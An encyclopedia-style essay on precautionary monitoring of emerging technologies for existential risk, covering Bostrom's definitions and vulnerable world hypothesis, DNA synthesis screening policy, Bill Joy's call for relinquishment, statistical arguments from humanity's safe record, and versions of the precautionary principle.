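# Precautionary monitoring of emerging technologies for existential risk

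## What existential risk, emerging technology and monitoring mean

Precautionary monitoring of emerging technologies is the proposal that societies should watch new technologies for signs of a threat to human survival and be ready to restrain them before harm is proven. Its supporters include philosophers, physicists, computer scientists and specialists in biosecurity, the effort to prevent the accidental or malicious spread of dangerous organisms. They worry about inventions such as engineered viruses or self-copying machines, because the first serious accident with one might cause human extinction. Opponents fear losing cures and other benefits, and they fear the powers that such a system would give governments. Both sides use several terms that people often confuse in ordinary speech.

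### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its usual meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by scope (how many people they would affect) and intensity (how badly). For example, he classed car theft as personal and endurable, genocide as local and terminal, and thinning of the ozone layer as global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal, meaning that their worst outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

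Bostrom uses "terminal" broadly. For an individual, he counted life imprisonment as terminal along with death, because the prisoner permanently loses the life they hoped to lead. Similarly, humanity could survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) reworded the second half of the definition as "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development", and listed four ways it could happen. Humanity might go extinct early. It might never reach what he calls technological maturity, the point at which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum, because it stagnates permanently. It might reach maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. Or it might reach maturity with good prospects and then ruin them.

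Under Bostrom's broad definition, a technology ban strict and lasting enough to rule out extinction could itself be an existential catastrophe, because one of his examples of stagnation is a stable world regime that blocks further technological change. Applying the definition also requires a judgment about which futures are "desirable". Bostrom's own standard, a technologically mature civilization, draws partly on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing.

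The philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys other definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. She asks, among other things, whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. For example, if a war left the survivors one chance in a thousand of ever rebuilding, a great future would still be possible, so in one sense their potential would be intact, but nearly all the expected value would be gone. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, in a part that Congress enacted in 2022, avoids this question by defining existential risk only as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. In the philosophical literature, the standard definition is still Bostrom's broader one, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

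A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a world scale, which humanity may survive. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) sets the threshold roughly, counting a disaster that killed 10 million people or did $10 trillion of damage but not one that killed 10,000 or did $10 billion of damage, and deliberately leaves the range in between vague. Global catastrophes in this sense have happened many times, and the book's partial list includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the Spanish flu and the two world wars. Existential risks are the subset from which there is no recovery. That difference matters more for policy than the difference in the number of deaths, because societies have mostly learned to manage hazards by suffering them, as when they wrote fire codes after fires. Nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards, so Bostrom and Cirkovic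 concluded that such risks have to be managed proactively.

Before the first test of an atomic bomb in 1945, some of the physicists who built it worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Later physics showed that this was impossible, but Bostrom still calls the test the first man-made existential risk, because the people responsible could not be certain of this at the time. Risk in this sense depends on the evidence available to whoever must decide. Bostrom and Cirkovic compare it to a cave that may or may not hold a lion, which is unsafe for someone who cannot see inside even if it is empty. This usage is sensible, but calling something a risk in this sense proves little by itself, because some doubt surrounds almost every new experiment. Without a rule for how much doubt is too much, everything new would count as a risk.

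### Emerging technology

Humanity has survived asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so they are unlikely to end the species in the next hundred. New and future technologies have no such record, and Bostrom therefore expects most existential risk in the foreseeable future to come from human activity, especially technological breakthroughs. He reported in 2013 that people who had studied existential risk typically estimated the total for this century at 10 to 20 percent, but added that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment.

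The literature on "emerging technology" is mostly about innovation and hardly at all about danger. Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, found 2,201 publications with the phrase or a close variant in the title, but no agreement about its meaning. They narrowed these to twelve core studies that helped define the term, and drew five attributes from them: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, coherence that persists over time, prominent impact, and uncertainty and ambiguity. The impact is uncertain because it lies mostly in the future. An emerging technology is therefore one whose development or use is still largely ahead of us. Nuclear fission, for example, was an emerging technology in 1939 but is no longer one in ordinary power reactors.

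On their account, a technology can be novel because of a new use as well as a new device. Wireless communication began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves, was then used to contact lighthouses that telegraph wires could not reach, and only later carried voices to mass audiences. Someone monitoring only new inventions would have treated it as known equipment. Broad labels such as "nanotechnology" and "synthetic biology" also complicate monitoring, because each covers techniques that differ in difficulty, applications and the people involved. A question such as whether nanotechnology is dangerous therefore seldom has a single answer.

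### Monitoring, oversight and surveillance

Monitoring, oversight and surveillance are easy to confuse, but the manufacture of DNA to order shows how they differ. A laboratory sends a company a sequence, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. The customer may be a vaccine project or someone who wants to assemble a virus. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, a programme page of the American standards agency NIST, calls this "dual-use potential". Monitoring is the systematic gathering of signs that a technology is becoming dangerous, and it does not include the power to stop anything. The company is monitoring when it compares each order with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms. Oversight is the authority to act on those signs by setting conditions, slowing work down or stopping it. A regulator who can halt the order has that authority. Surveillance is the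 watching of people, as when a state reads its citizens' messages or tracks their purchases in the hope of finding a poisoner.

Real arrangements mix the three. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces how screening in the United States grew from a voluntary industry practice into a matter for presidents and Congress. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy backed by penalties. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, scientists who take federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of the sequence. Screening orders is monitoring, and the penalties for violators, who can lose their funding at once and stay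 ineligible for up to five years, are oversight. Suppliers must also verify who their customers are and keep records for at least eight years, and flagged orders go to authorities such as the FBI. Here, monitoring a technology also involves watching people, and no redesign could remove the overlap entirely, because every suspicious order comes from a customer.

The example also shows that a working system can fall well short of its purpose. The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has pointed out that an attacker could also order many fragments shorter than the threshold from different suppliers and join them together (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). He still welcomed the policy because, in his view, it makes misuse harder.

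### How the concern arose

Nuclear physicists were the first to worry in this way about their own work. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, in a chapter of *The Invisible Future*, count Albert Einstein among the earliest doubters because his 1939 letter to President Roosevelt called for "watchfulness, and if necessary quick action". That reading is generous, since Einstein was warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The quick action he had in mind included faster American research on uranium, which led to the American bomb.

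Serious discussion of restraint began only after Hiroshima. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, helped write a report proposing that nations hand dangerous nuclear work over to an international agency. The United States presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, but the member states never adopted it, and the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949. The scientists' movement did leave lasting institutions. In 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* began printing the Doomsday Clock on its cover to show its estimate of nuclear danger in minutes to midnight. In 1957 scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting at the Pugwash Conferences on arms control.

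Half a century later the worry spread from physics to other fields, largely through one magazine article. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could make humans an endangered species. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, and had written software that much of the internet ran on. Markoff (2000), reporting on the essay when it appeared, described him as an unlikely prophet in an industry given to optimism and self-congratulation.

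Joy singled out these three fields because their products may be able to copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many", he wrote. An ordinary weapon does damage roughly in proportion to how much of it is built and delivered, but the size of a replicator's release hardly matters, since a single organism or machine that keeps doubling has more than a trillion descendants after forty rounds. An accident in one laboratory could therefore do as much harm as a deliberate attack, and it would be hard to reverse. Joy took his most extreme case from the engineer Eric Drexler, who had imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that spread on the wind and reduce the living world to dust within days. Nanotechnologists call this the "gray goo" problem.

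Joy also argued that the new technologies would be easier to get than nuclear weapons, which had stayed in the hands of states because they required rare materials and closely guarded information. He expected the new fields to need neither large plants nor rare materials, so that knowledge alone would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. He added that companies were developing these technologies for profit, through a series of steps that each looked sensible by itself. He overstated the contrast with the twentieth century, since the germs in the old biological arsenals could copy themselves too. He also thought the breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that build things atom by atom, was quite likely within twenty years, but it had not happened by 2020. His point about access has held up better, since laboratories can now print DNA on a benchtop machine.

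Joy first considered two other responses to the dangers. Emigration into space would abandon most people, and the dangers might well follow the emigrants. Defensive shields, such as Drexler's idea of an artificial immune system for the biosphere, could harm what they were meant to protect. Joy instead proposed what he called relinquishment, in which people would hold back the most dangerous technologies by choosing not to seek some of the knowledge behind them. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the 1972 international convention that banned them. The precedent is mixed, because the Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

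Joy recognized that relinquishment would need verification, and that verification would be harder than in 1945. Instruments can detect the radioactivity from a nuclear test, and military work on the atom was fairly easy to distinguish from civilian work. Genetic engineering to make a medicine may look much the same from outside as genetic engineering to make a plague. Inspectors would have to enter commercial laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, and Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and trade secrets.

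The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions about intelligent machines had first alarmed Joy, replied within months. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the technologies were inevitable and that the proper response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. The two men agreed that some control was needed but disagreed about whether it should ever include giving up a line of research altogether.

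Researchers then began to publish on existential risk, and universities opened centres to study it. Bostrom's first paper on the subject appeared in 2002. Its list of possible disasters included a catch-all entry for "something unforeseen". He later developed this idea into the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some invention may by default destroy the civilization that makes it. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees published *Our Final Century*, which gave present civilization no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving to 2100. Oxford University opened the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 with Bostrom as its director, and the institute closed in 2024. Rees helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012.

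Bostrom, Rees and Joy all wrote about disasters that had not happened, and in several cases about machines that did not exist. They could offer arguments and analogies, but not the record of harm that a court or safety agency normally relies on. If such a record appeared, it might come too late to be useful. This raises the question of whether societies should watch and restrain a technology before anyone can show that it is dangerous.

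## The argument that dangerous inventions cannot be foreseen

The case for acting before there is proof of harm starts from invention in general rather than from any particular machine or virus. It has four premises:

1. People will go on inventing.
2. Some of the things they could invent would ruin civilization.
3. The danger of such an invention may not show until someone has made it.
4. Nobody can undo an invention.

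If all four premises are true, a society that waits for proof may one day invent something ruinous without knowing it and be unable to undo it. The premises don't show that this will happen, because people could go on inventing forever without producing anything ruinous, or they could find a defence in time. A stronger conclusion needs an account of how such an invention would do its damage and why existing institutions would fail to stop it. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) is the best-known attempt to give one.

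### The urn and "easy nukes"

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technology. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, because humanity is good at drawing balls and cannot put any back. He counts ideologies and ways of organizing people as technologies too, so a black ball need not be a device.

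To show how humanity could have been less lucky, Bostrom retells the history of the atomic bomb with one fact changed. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but Szilard could not have known this then. Bostrom imagines that a nuclear explosion had instead needed only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

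In that world, few physicists will listen if Szilard asks them to stop publishing without saying why, but if he explains, he spreads the secret. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Even if he persuades Einstein and President Roosevelt, as the real Szilard did, and the government bans nuclear physics, it must close university departments without giving a reason. The excluded physicists will speculate about the reason until some of them work it out, and scientists abroad will make the same discovery independently. In Bostrom's optimistic version, after the first few cities have been destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possessing them. In his pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more, and the surviving knowledge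 remains a threat to whoever rebuilds.

The story shows that humanity got through the discovery of fission partly because of a lucky fact about nature. It does not show that a technology like the one it describes exists. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), makes the story's premise seem less far-fetched by calculating how little energy a bomb needs. The energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost around $50,000 as electricity. Nuclear weapons are expensive because their materials are hard to make, and a cheaper route to the same energy would not violate conservation of energy.

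### What the vulnerable world hypothesis states

The vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom defines it more precisely as the claim that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point reach "a set of capabilities" that make its devastation "extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

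Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition" and defines it by three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even if more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes it. Second, the world has a limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests discourage it. Third, people and states have diverse motivations. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

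He also defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or as a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. That share is more than double the share killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. In the Great Depression, world output fell by an estimated 15 percent or less and mostly recovered within a few years.

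Humanity could survive such an event and rebuild, so the threshold marks a very large global catastrophe and not necessarily an existential one. Bostrom set it there because he thought a disaster well short of extinction would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic prevention. He mentions a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe, but his paper is mostly about the weaker one. Anyone who cites the hypothesis as a reason to fear extinction needs the stronger version, which requires more proof.

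The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed, because the default condition could change. The changes Bostrom considers, which include worldwide surveillance, are drastic enough to be dangerous themselves. He says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four ways an invention could be ruinous

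Bostrom classifies vulnerabilities by how the damage would come about. "Easy nukes" is his example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The harder a technology is to use, the more damage each use must do for it to qualify. If a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead use that year to make a germ that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom would expect civilization to fall within a few years, because only one team anywhere would have to succeed.

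In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have strong incentives to do it, even if they are not fanatics. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers could have retaliated after a nuclear attack, partly because their missile submarines were hard to find, which made striking first unattractive. Had submarines been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have suffered relatively little harm. Each government would have known that the other knew this, and mutual fear could have started a war that neither wanted. Bostrom adds that a race to build superintelligent machines could take a similar form if the leading developer had to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone less careful.

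In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each gain a little from doing something slightly harmful, and the combined harm devastates civilization. Bostrom imagines a "worse global warming", in which the climate responds so strongly to carbon dioxide that the world warms by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. He concedes that complex life might never have evolved on such a planet, so he offers a case closer to reality, in which industry might have found far more uses for chlorofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that also trap heat very strongly, with delayed effects on the climate. Governments in fact phased these gases out under the Montreal Protocol because they damaged the ozone layer, so the semi-anarchic world can sometimes deal with problems of this kind.

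Type-0 disasters are purely accidental. The technology carries a hidden risk, and even responsible, well-coordinated people would go ahead with it because they expected the benefits to outweigh the harms. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" example, a particle physics experiment starts a reaction that consumes the planet by converting ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but Bostrom worries that such a calculation could contain a mistake, as one did in 1954. Before the American nuclear test called Castle Bravo, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. It did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Nine years earlier, physicists at the same laboratory had also relied on calculation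 to dismiss the fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake was in the 1954 calculation instead.

The danger has to be hidden only in the accidental type. Both sides of an arms race can usually see what they are doing, and scientists warned about global warming long before its worst effects. In these cases, people have reasons to carry on anyway. The vulnerable world hypothesis could therefore be true even if people could foresee every dangerous invention, and better foresight would not be enough to make such a world safe.

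### What a safe past can show

People have been inventing for thousands of years, and no civilization seems to have destroyed itself with its own invention. This looks like good evidence that black balls are rare or absent, and the urn model offers a way to test its strength.

Suppose that each draw is independent and that some unknown share *p* of the balls is black. Suppose also that, before the first draw, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. For a given *p*, the chance that *n* draws in a row are safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of *p* is 1/(*n* + 1). In the same way, the average chance of *n* + *m* safe draws in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the chance of the longer run by that of the shorter one gives the chance that the next *m* draws are safe, given that the past *n* were, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n*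 + *m* + 1). The chance of at least one black ball among them is what remains:

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

After 100 safe draws, the risk in the next draw is 1 in 102, or just under 1 percent. Over the next 100 draws it is 100/201, or about 50 percent. The risk depends mainly on how many inventions are still to come compared with the number already made, so it is also about 50 percent for the thousand draws that follow a thousand safe ones. If the pace of invention is rising, a long safe record is less reassuring than its length suggests.

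The 50 percent figure depends heavily on the uniform prior, which implies that the first invention ever made had an even chance of being ruinous. That is hard to believe. Someone could instead start with even odds that the urn has no black balls, and use the uniform prior only for the case in which it has some. After 100 safe draws, they should put the chance of a black ball in the next 100 at about half a percent, a hundredth of the earlier figure, from the same evidence. But if one ball in a thousand is black, 100 draws would all be safe about 90 percent of the time, and the next thousand would still have a 63 percent chance of including a disaster. A safe past is strong evidence that black balls are not common, but it barely helps distinguish an urn with a few from an urn with none. Maxwell Tabarrok concludes in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that statistics cannot decide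 the matter until somebody draws a black ball or empties the urn.

The draws are not really alike, either. Bostrom grants that the urn must be "highly tubular", because some technologies have to come before others. The invention of the plough is weak evidence of what people will do with synthetic viruses. If only inventions of comparable power count, *n* is small and the safe record is short.

Survivors also have a biased view of the past. If an earlier invention had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to record it, so every observer finds a history free of extinction, however dangerous that history was. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) traces this worry to work on natural disasters. Max Tegmark and Bostrom argued in 2005 that if intelligent observers take at least 4.6 billion years to appear, life's long survival on Earth cannot rule out that disasters typically sterilize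 planets every thousand years. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom later named the unobservable histories the "anthropic shadow". If they are right, a record without extinctions has little or no value as evidence. In the urn example, the observer would have to return to the uniform prior, and the chance of a black ball in the next 100 draws would be 99 percent instead of 50 percent.

The philosopher Thomas disagrees. He argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that it does not matter in itself whether they could have had different evidence. He compares two studies of a diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians and finds that none has died of a heart attack learns nothing about their diet, because anyone who had died would not be in the group. A researcher who picks ten people at random in their youth and finds them all alive at 100 learns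 a good deal. Thomas argues that survival over a long period is likewise evidence that fatal events are rare. Given survival, the record tends to understate the rate of dangerous events, but in his analysis the two effects cancel, so a long record remains a reliable guide.

His argument seems right as a matter of ordinary probability, although philosophers still dispute how to treat one's own existence as evidence. The dispute matters less to the vulnerable world hypothesis than it first appears, because an invention that killed 15 percent of humanity would leave billions of witnesses. The anthropic shadow could hide past extinctions but not most of the events that Bostrom counts as devastation, and history contains no such event.

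Nielsen also doubts the argument that if a few common substances could set off a planet-wide disaster, chance would have mixed them long ago. There are so many ways to arrange molecules that billions of years of random mixing have tried only a minute fraction of them, and a designer who understands the chemistry does not search at random. The absence of such a disaster in nature is therefore weak evidence that a clever person could not find a way to cause one.

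### Why the bound on natural extinction does not carry over

In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter in a report by the British government's chief scientific adviser, Beckstead and Ord (2014) argued from humanity's survival record that the chance of extinction from natural causes is unlikely to exceed somewhere between 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000 per century.

The higher figure comes from the age of our own species, about 200,000 years or 2,000 centuries. If the risk were 1 in 500 per century, the chance of surviving that long would be (1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.8 percent. A larger risk would make humanity's survival even more surprising. The lower figure uses *Homo erectus*, a close relative that lasted about 1.8 million years, or 18,000 centuries. At 1 in 5,000 per century, its chance of lasting so long would be (1 − 1/5,000)¹⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.7 percent. (The chapter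 gives both results as under 2 percent, a slip that does not affect the argument.)

The calculation works only if the danger stays roughly the same from one century to the next. That is reasonable for asteroids and supervolcanoes, but plainly false for technology. People have lived with nuclear weapons for only 81 years. By the standard that gives 1 in 500 for natural disasters, surviving that long rules out only an extinction risk above about 99 percent per century. Future technologies have no record at all. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019), which gives a later estimate, explicitly leaves out human-made risks because its method draws on many thousands of years of exposure to the same hazards.

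Beckstead and Ord think the little available evidence suggests the opposite. President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Beckstead and Ord doubt that humanity could face crises like that for 500 centuries, let alone 5,000, without causing a catastrophe. Kennedy's figure was only his own impression, and it referred to war rather than extinction. Scholars still disagree about how much luck it took to avoid nuclear war during the Cold War.

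Toby Ord later estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that unforeseen human-made risks have a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He gave engineered pandemics the same 1 in 30, and all natural risks together, including asteroids and volcanoes, 1 in 10,000. On these numbers, unforeseen human-made risks are more than 300 times as likely to cause one as all natural risks combined. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, an essay on unforeseen risks, a neglected category, reprints his table of estimates.

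Ord reached the figure by judgment, not calculation. He asks readers to imagine that scientists in 1930 had listed the existential risks of the next hundred years. They would have missed most of those on his own list, especially the human-made ones. He sees no slowdown since then in how often people discover or create such risks, and human power is still growing. This is a good reason to expect surprises, but not a reason to put the chance at 1 in 30 instead of 1 in 300. Ord intended his numbers only as a guide to the order of magnitude.

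### Objections to the premises

Bostrom assumes that if there is a black ball in the urn and research continues, somebody will eventually pull it out. Nielsen, who takes the hypothesis seriously, points out that the space of possible technologies is so vast that people will probably never discover most of them. Even endless invention might therefore never reach a ruinous one. The reply is that researchers do not explore this space evenly. They look for cheap, powerful ways to release energy or alter living things, and those are the regions where a black ball seems most likely to be.

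Ćirković gives this point more weight in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom in *Global Policy*. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random, when every branch of technology grows by steps that engineers can explain. Experts might therefore be able to identify dangerous technologies, the black balls in Bostrom's urn, before anyone invents them. If he is right, the premise that danger may not be apparent beforehand is too pessimistic.

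The history of the atomic bomb contains evidence for both views. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy. He predicted, "as an expert in explosives", that the bomb would never go off. Yet H. G. Wells had described atomic warfare in a 1914 novel, which Ćirković notes helped to inspire Szilard. At least two people foresaw the danger years or decades ahead, although the leading authorities did not.

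A clearer surprise came from biology. Beckstead and Ord recount how, in 2001, Australian researchers modified mousepox, a virus that is normally harmless to the mice it infects, and accidentally made it so lethal that it killed 60 percent of them, including mice immune to the original strain. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be unknown there, since carbon dioxide smothers most flames. But magnesium burns in carbon dioxide, and a chemist who made a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the whole surface alight. The danger would seem absurd until the inhabitants understood the chemistry, and then anyone could start the fire. Nielsen has made only rough checks of the chemistry, but the example shows how a danger can appear at the same time as the knowledge needed to recognize it.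 Together these cases support the modest form of the premise, that some dangers will be visible to somebody in advance, but not necessarily all of them.

A common objection to the claim that some inventions are ruinous is that hardly anyone wants mass destruction. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide, though very few of them have the skill and patience to cause mass destruction. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a strong desire for biological weapons, yet its attempts to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 caused no known casualties. Its failure is reassuring about present technology, but less so about the case the hypothesis describes, in which a future technology needs no skill.

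Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether a given black ball would need one attacker or ten thousand, so he spreads the possibilities evenly over a range of three to six powers of ten. Halving the residual moves it by only about a third of one power of ten. Ćirković is more hopeful. He argues that the residual is not a fixed group and that totalitarian rule adds to it by turning its victims against humanity. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards beat her father to death. The idea is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence about who becomes a mass murderer.

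An objection about motives applies only to the "easy nukes" kind of danger. Accidents and arms races can happen without malice. For dangers that resemble climate change, Bostrom suspects that half the world's population would take the harmful action if it saved each person less than 1 percent of their income.

The best answer to the premise that nobody can undo an invention is that people can develop defences against dangerous ones. People cannot forget how to make a virus, but they can make vaccines. Bostrom accepts that vulnerabilities can close as well as open, and Tabarrok uses this to argue for faster progress. He assumes that every black ball has at least one antidote somewhere in the urn, and that a world with all possible technologies would be stable. On these assumptions, the only danger comes from the order in which inventions arrive. He concludes that having more people draw at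 once reduces the risk, because an antidote is then more likely to arrive together with the black ball it counters.

This effect works in the direction claimed, but it can be tiny. Suppose an urn of 1,000 balls contains one black ball and one antidote. If people draw the balls one at a time in random order, the antidote has a 50 percent chance of coming after the black ball. If they draw ten at a time, that chance falls only to about 49.5 percent, because the two balls rarely come out in the same draw. With five black balls, each with its own antidote, the chance that every antidote comes before its black ball in a one-by-one draw is only 1 in 32.

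Tabarrok's point about speed is stronger. If a defence would normally follow a weapon by twenty years, doubling the pace of all research cuts the dangerous period to ten. This helps when the world can survive for a while without the defence, as it has with nuclear weapons, but not when an invention does its damage at once. A defence also has to reach people, and factories, hospitals and legislatures may not speed up as much as laboratories do. Some weapons have no known defence at all. There is still no reliable one against a large nuclear attack after eight decades, and Bostrom thinks destruction might keep the advantage even in a civilization with every feasible technology.

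David Manheim's *The fragile world hypothesis* (2020), one of the replies to Bostrom that Ćirković cites, questions whether ruin must come from a particular invention. Manheim argues that technological societies may become so complex and interdependent that a combination of ordinary failures could bring them down. He treats this fragility as a variety of vulnerable world. If he is right, there may be no single black ball to look for and no single countermeasure to develop, and each added technology, even a protective one, could make the whole system harder to keep running.

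The last objection is that the hypothesis as a whole may be untestable. Nielsen grants that no ordinary experiment could settle it. Even if someone invented a cheap device that destroyed civilization, this would not show that the outcome had been nearly inevitable. The opposite view, which Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, has the same weakness. It holds roughly that people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make their own end almost certain, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. Nielsen admits that he held this view for most of his life without arguing for it, and thinks that most people who work on advanced technology still do.

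In *Existential security*, also published in *Global Policy*, Hobson and Corry (2023) object to treating an untested possibility as an emergency. They argue that a threat is direct and close at hand, while a risk concerns the conditions under which harm might one day arise. In their view, applying the language of security to risks invites exceptional measures without limit, because there are always more possibilities to guard against. They count Bostrom among the worst offenders. This is somewhat unfair, since his paper offers no overall verdict on the measures it describes, but the objection does apply to anyone who moves straight from the hypothesis to emergency powers.

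Narrower claims are easier to test than the hypothesis. For example, whether five semi-skilled people could make a pandemic virus within a year depends on laboratory methods, equipment and training. Specialists can investigate this without waiting for anyone to try, and the answer may change as the equipment improves.

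## Which precautionary principle fits a threat to human survival

Someone has to decide what laboratories may do during the time it takes to find out whether five people could build a pandemic virus. People who favour caution usually appeal to "the precautionary principle", the idea that society may or must act against a possible harm before anyone has proven it. That name covers several principles, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* has a plural title because some are rules about what to do, some are about what to believe, and others are about how to reach a decision.

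The precautionary principle entered law through environmental policy, taking shape in West Germany in the mid-1970s. In 1987 the countries around the North Sea adopted a version to control pollution. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein noted in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that variations of it appeared in at least fourteen international documents. The North Sea governments were worried about fish stocks, and a rule that suits fisheries may not suit the risk of human extinction, which can happen only once.

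The philosopher Neil Manson found that all versions of the precautionary principle have three parts, and Turner and Hartzell (2004) built on his analysis in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. The damage condition specifies how bad the possible harm must be. The knowledge condition specifies how much evidence must link an activity to that harm. The remedy specifies what people must then do. For example, a rule might require regulators to halt an experiment (remedy) if credible evidence suggests (knowledge) that it could start a pandemic (damage). Requiring them to inspect the experiment instead would make the rule much milder, but it would still be called a precautionary principle.

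### The Rio and Wingspread versions

The most quoted version of the principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Its damage condition is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, and its knowledge condition is a lack of full scientific certainty. When both conditions are met, governments may not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection.

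The Rio declaration's precautionary principle requires very little. Turner and Hartzell point out that a government that takes no precautions still complies if it gives a reason other than scientific uncertainty, such as expense. The declaration permits monitoring and even a ban, but its principle requires at most that governments study the threat instead of dismissing it. Sunstein considers such weak versions trivial because everybody already accepts them. The philosopher Daniel Steel disagrees. He reads Rio as a rule for choosing decision methods, which excludes any method that cannot reach a decision when the numbers are missing, such as ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which needs a probability for each outcome. The historical record supports Steel here, because regulators often did treat missing proof as a reason to wait, for example over asbestos and lung disease.

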